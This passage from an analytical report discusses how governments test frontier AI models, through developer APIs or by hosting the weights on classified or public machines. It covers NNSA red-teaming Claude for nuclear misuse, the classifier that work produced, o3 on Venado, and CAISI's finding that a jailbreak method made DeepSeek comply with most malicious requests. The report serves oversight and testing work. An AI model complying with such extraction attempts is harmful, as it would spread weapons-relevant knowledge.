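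The developer could do much of this for the testers. Its engineers could run a fine-tuning job or record the model's internal activity and hand over the results, and government testers could sit next to them while they worked. This would take up the developer's staff time, and the testers would have to trust that the developer ran the right version of the model, but the weights would not have to leave the developer's systems.

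It is harder to keep the questions secret this way, because when a tester uses a developer's API, the developer's computers receive every question in readable form. A biologist testing for unpublished weapons risks, or an NNSA scientist who knows which details of a bomb design matter, may not be allowed to send their questions to a company. Even if the company promises not to read them, a spy who has broken into its systems could. For these tests, the government needs a copy of the model on a machine cleared to handle the questions, whether it owns or rents the machine.

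For ordinary tests in 2023, an API would have been enough if the developer had given testers unfiltered access and let them fine-tune the model. Hosting was worth the trouble for fewer tests, mainly those that used classified questions or examined the model's internal workings, and neither kind needed a large machine.

### Claude in a top secret environment

The first of these arrangements to become public began in April 2024, when NNSA started testing whether people could misuse Claude 3 Sonnet for nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the testing took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. NNSA's specialists tried to get harmful information from the model. They moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet later in the year, and the pilot was due to run until February 2025.

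Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has said publicly whose computers they used. The best clue is Axios' report that Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon to prepare Claude for the government. The model probably ran in a classified part of Amazon's cloud. If so, a copy of the weights moved there from the systems that served Anthropic's ordinary customers. There is no sign that NNSA put the model on Sierra or another of its supercomputers. This evidence is indirect, but it fits the verdict that renting was easier.

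The main purpose was testing. Anthropic says NNSA staff spent a year trying to break Claude "in a secure environment" before the two sides started to build defences. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) adds that they were also looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings, so testing and future use overlapped. NNSA's role has since become formal. The Department of Energy's *AI* page says the department, through NNSA, leads the US government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risks.

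Anthropic did not publish the testers' findings, but the work led to a tool that could be used outside the classified environment. NNSA listed warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine, at a level of secrecy that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic. The company used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. On several hundred artificial examples, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying conversations and raised no false alarms. It did worse on real conversations, where it flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East. A government can thus share part of what it learns in a secret test without revealing its secrets, and the company can use it while keeping its customers' data private.

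The partnership depended on both sides' goodwill. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology after a dispute over its military use. A government-owned machine would not have protected the tests from such an order.

### OpenAI's models on Venado

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to place o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Researchers at all three of NNSA's weapons laboratories would share the model. Los Alamos's announcement said that Venado would move to a classified network. The laboratory had always planned this move, according to its *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025).

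Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by August OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado's Nvidia GH200 chips, and NNSA (2025) confirmed that the machine was running OpenAI's models. Venado is on a classified network and cannot send queries to OpenAI's ordinary servers, so the model's weights must have been moved to it. This is the clearest known case of a frontier developer putting a closed model on a public supercomputer.

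Los Alamos wanted to use the model to speed up national security research, not to test it. The laboratory had previously worked with OpenAI on AI safety and helped to assess o1's reasoning, but that work was separate from the installation on Venado. Running a model on a government machine does not automatically let the government examine it, because the developer can encrypt the stored weights and keep control of the software. The laboratory's scientists would then have little more than a private API.

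Even so, Venado supports the conclusion about Sierra. Both machines belonged to NNSA's laboratories, had Nvidia chips and were suitable for classified work. Once OpenAI had agreed, a machine that ranked only 19th in the world was good enough, and the installation took about seven months from the announcement. A determined government might have installed a model faster in 2023, but it would have been the first to try. OpenAI also had better reasons to agree in 2025 than in 2023, as AI companies were by then competing for government contracts.

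### DeepSeek's open weights and Isambard-AI

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Anyone could download DeepSeek's weights, so CAISI did not need the company's permission and put no secrets at risk. The newest of the three models, V3.1, has 671 billion parameters and fits on 17 A100s with 80 gigabytes each. A British or American university could have found that many chips in 2023.

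DeepSeek's models were also much closer to the frontier than BLOOM was when it was released. Being able to test open weights therefore matters more now than it did in 2023, though it still does not help with testing the best closed models.

Britain's AI Security Institute can likewise use its share of Isambard-AI to fine-tune an open-weight model and study its internal workings without anyone's permission. No developer is publicly known to have put a closed model on Isambard-AI, and the institute appears to test most closed models through the developers' own systems. For example, it reports the cost of its hacking tests as a price per attempt, which is how API users normally pay.

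Isambard-AI has the same type of chip as the machine on which Los Alamos runs o3, so hardware can't be what prevents it from hosting a frontier model. OpenAI or another developer could probably install a model in Bristol without much new software. The developer would still have to be satisfied with the security of a university machine that many other researchers use, and the institute would have to show that it needed the weights for tests it could not do through an API.
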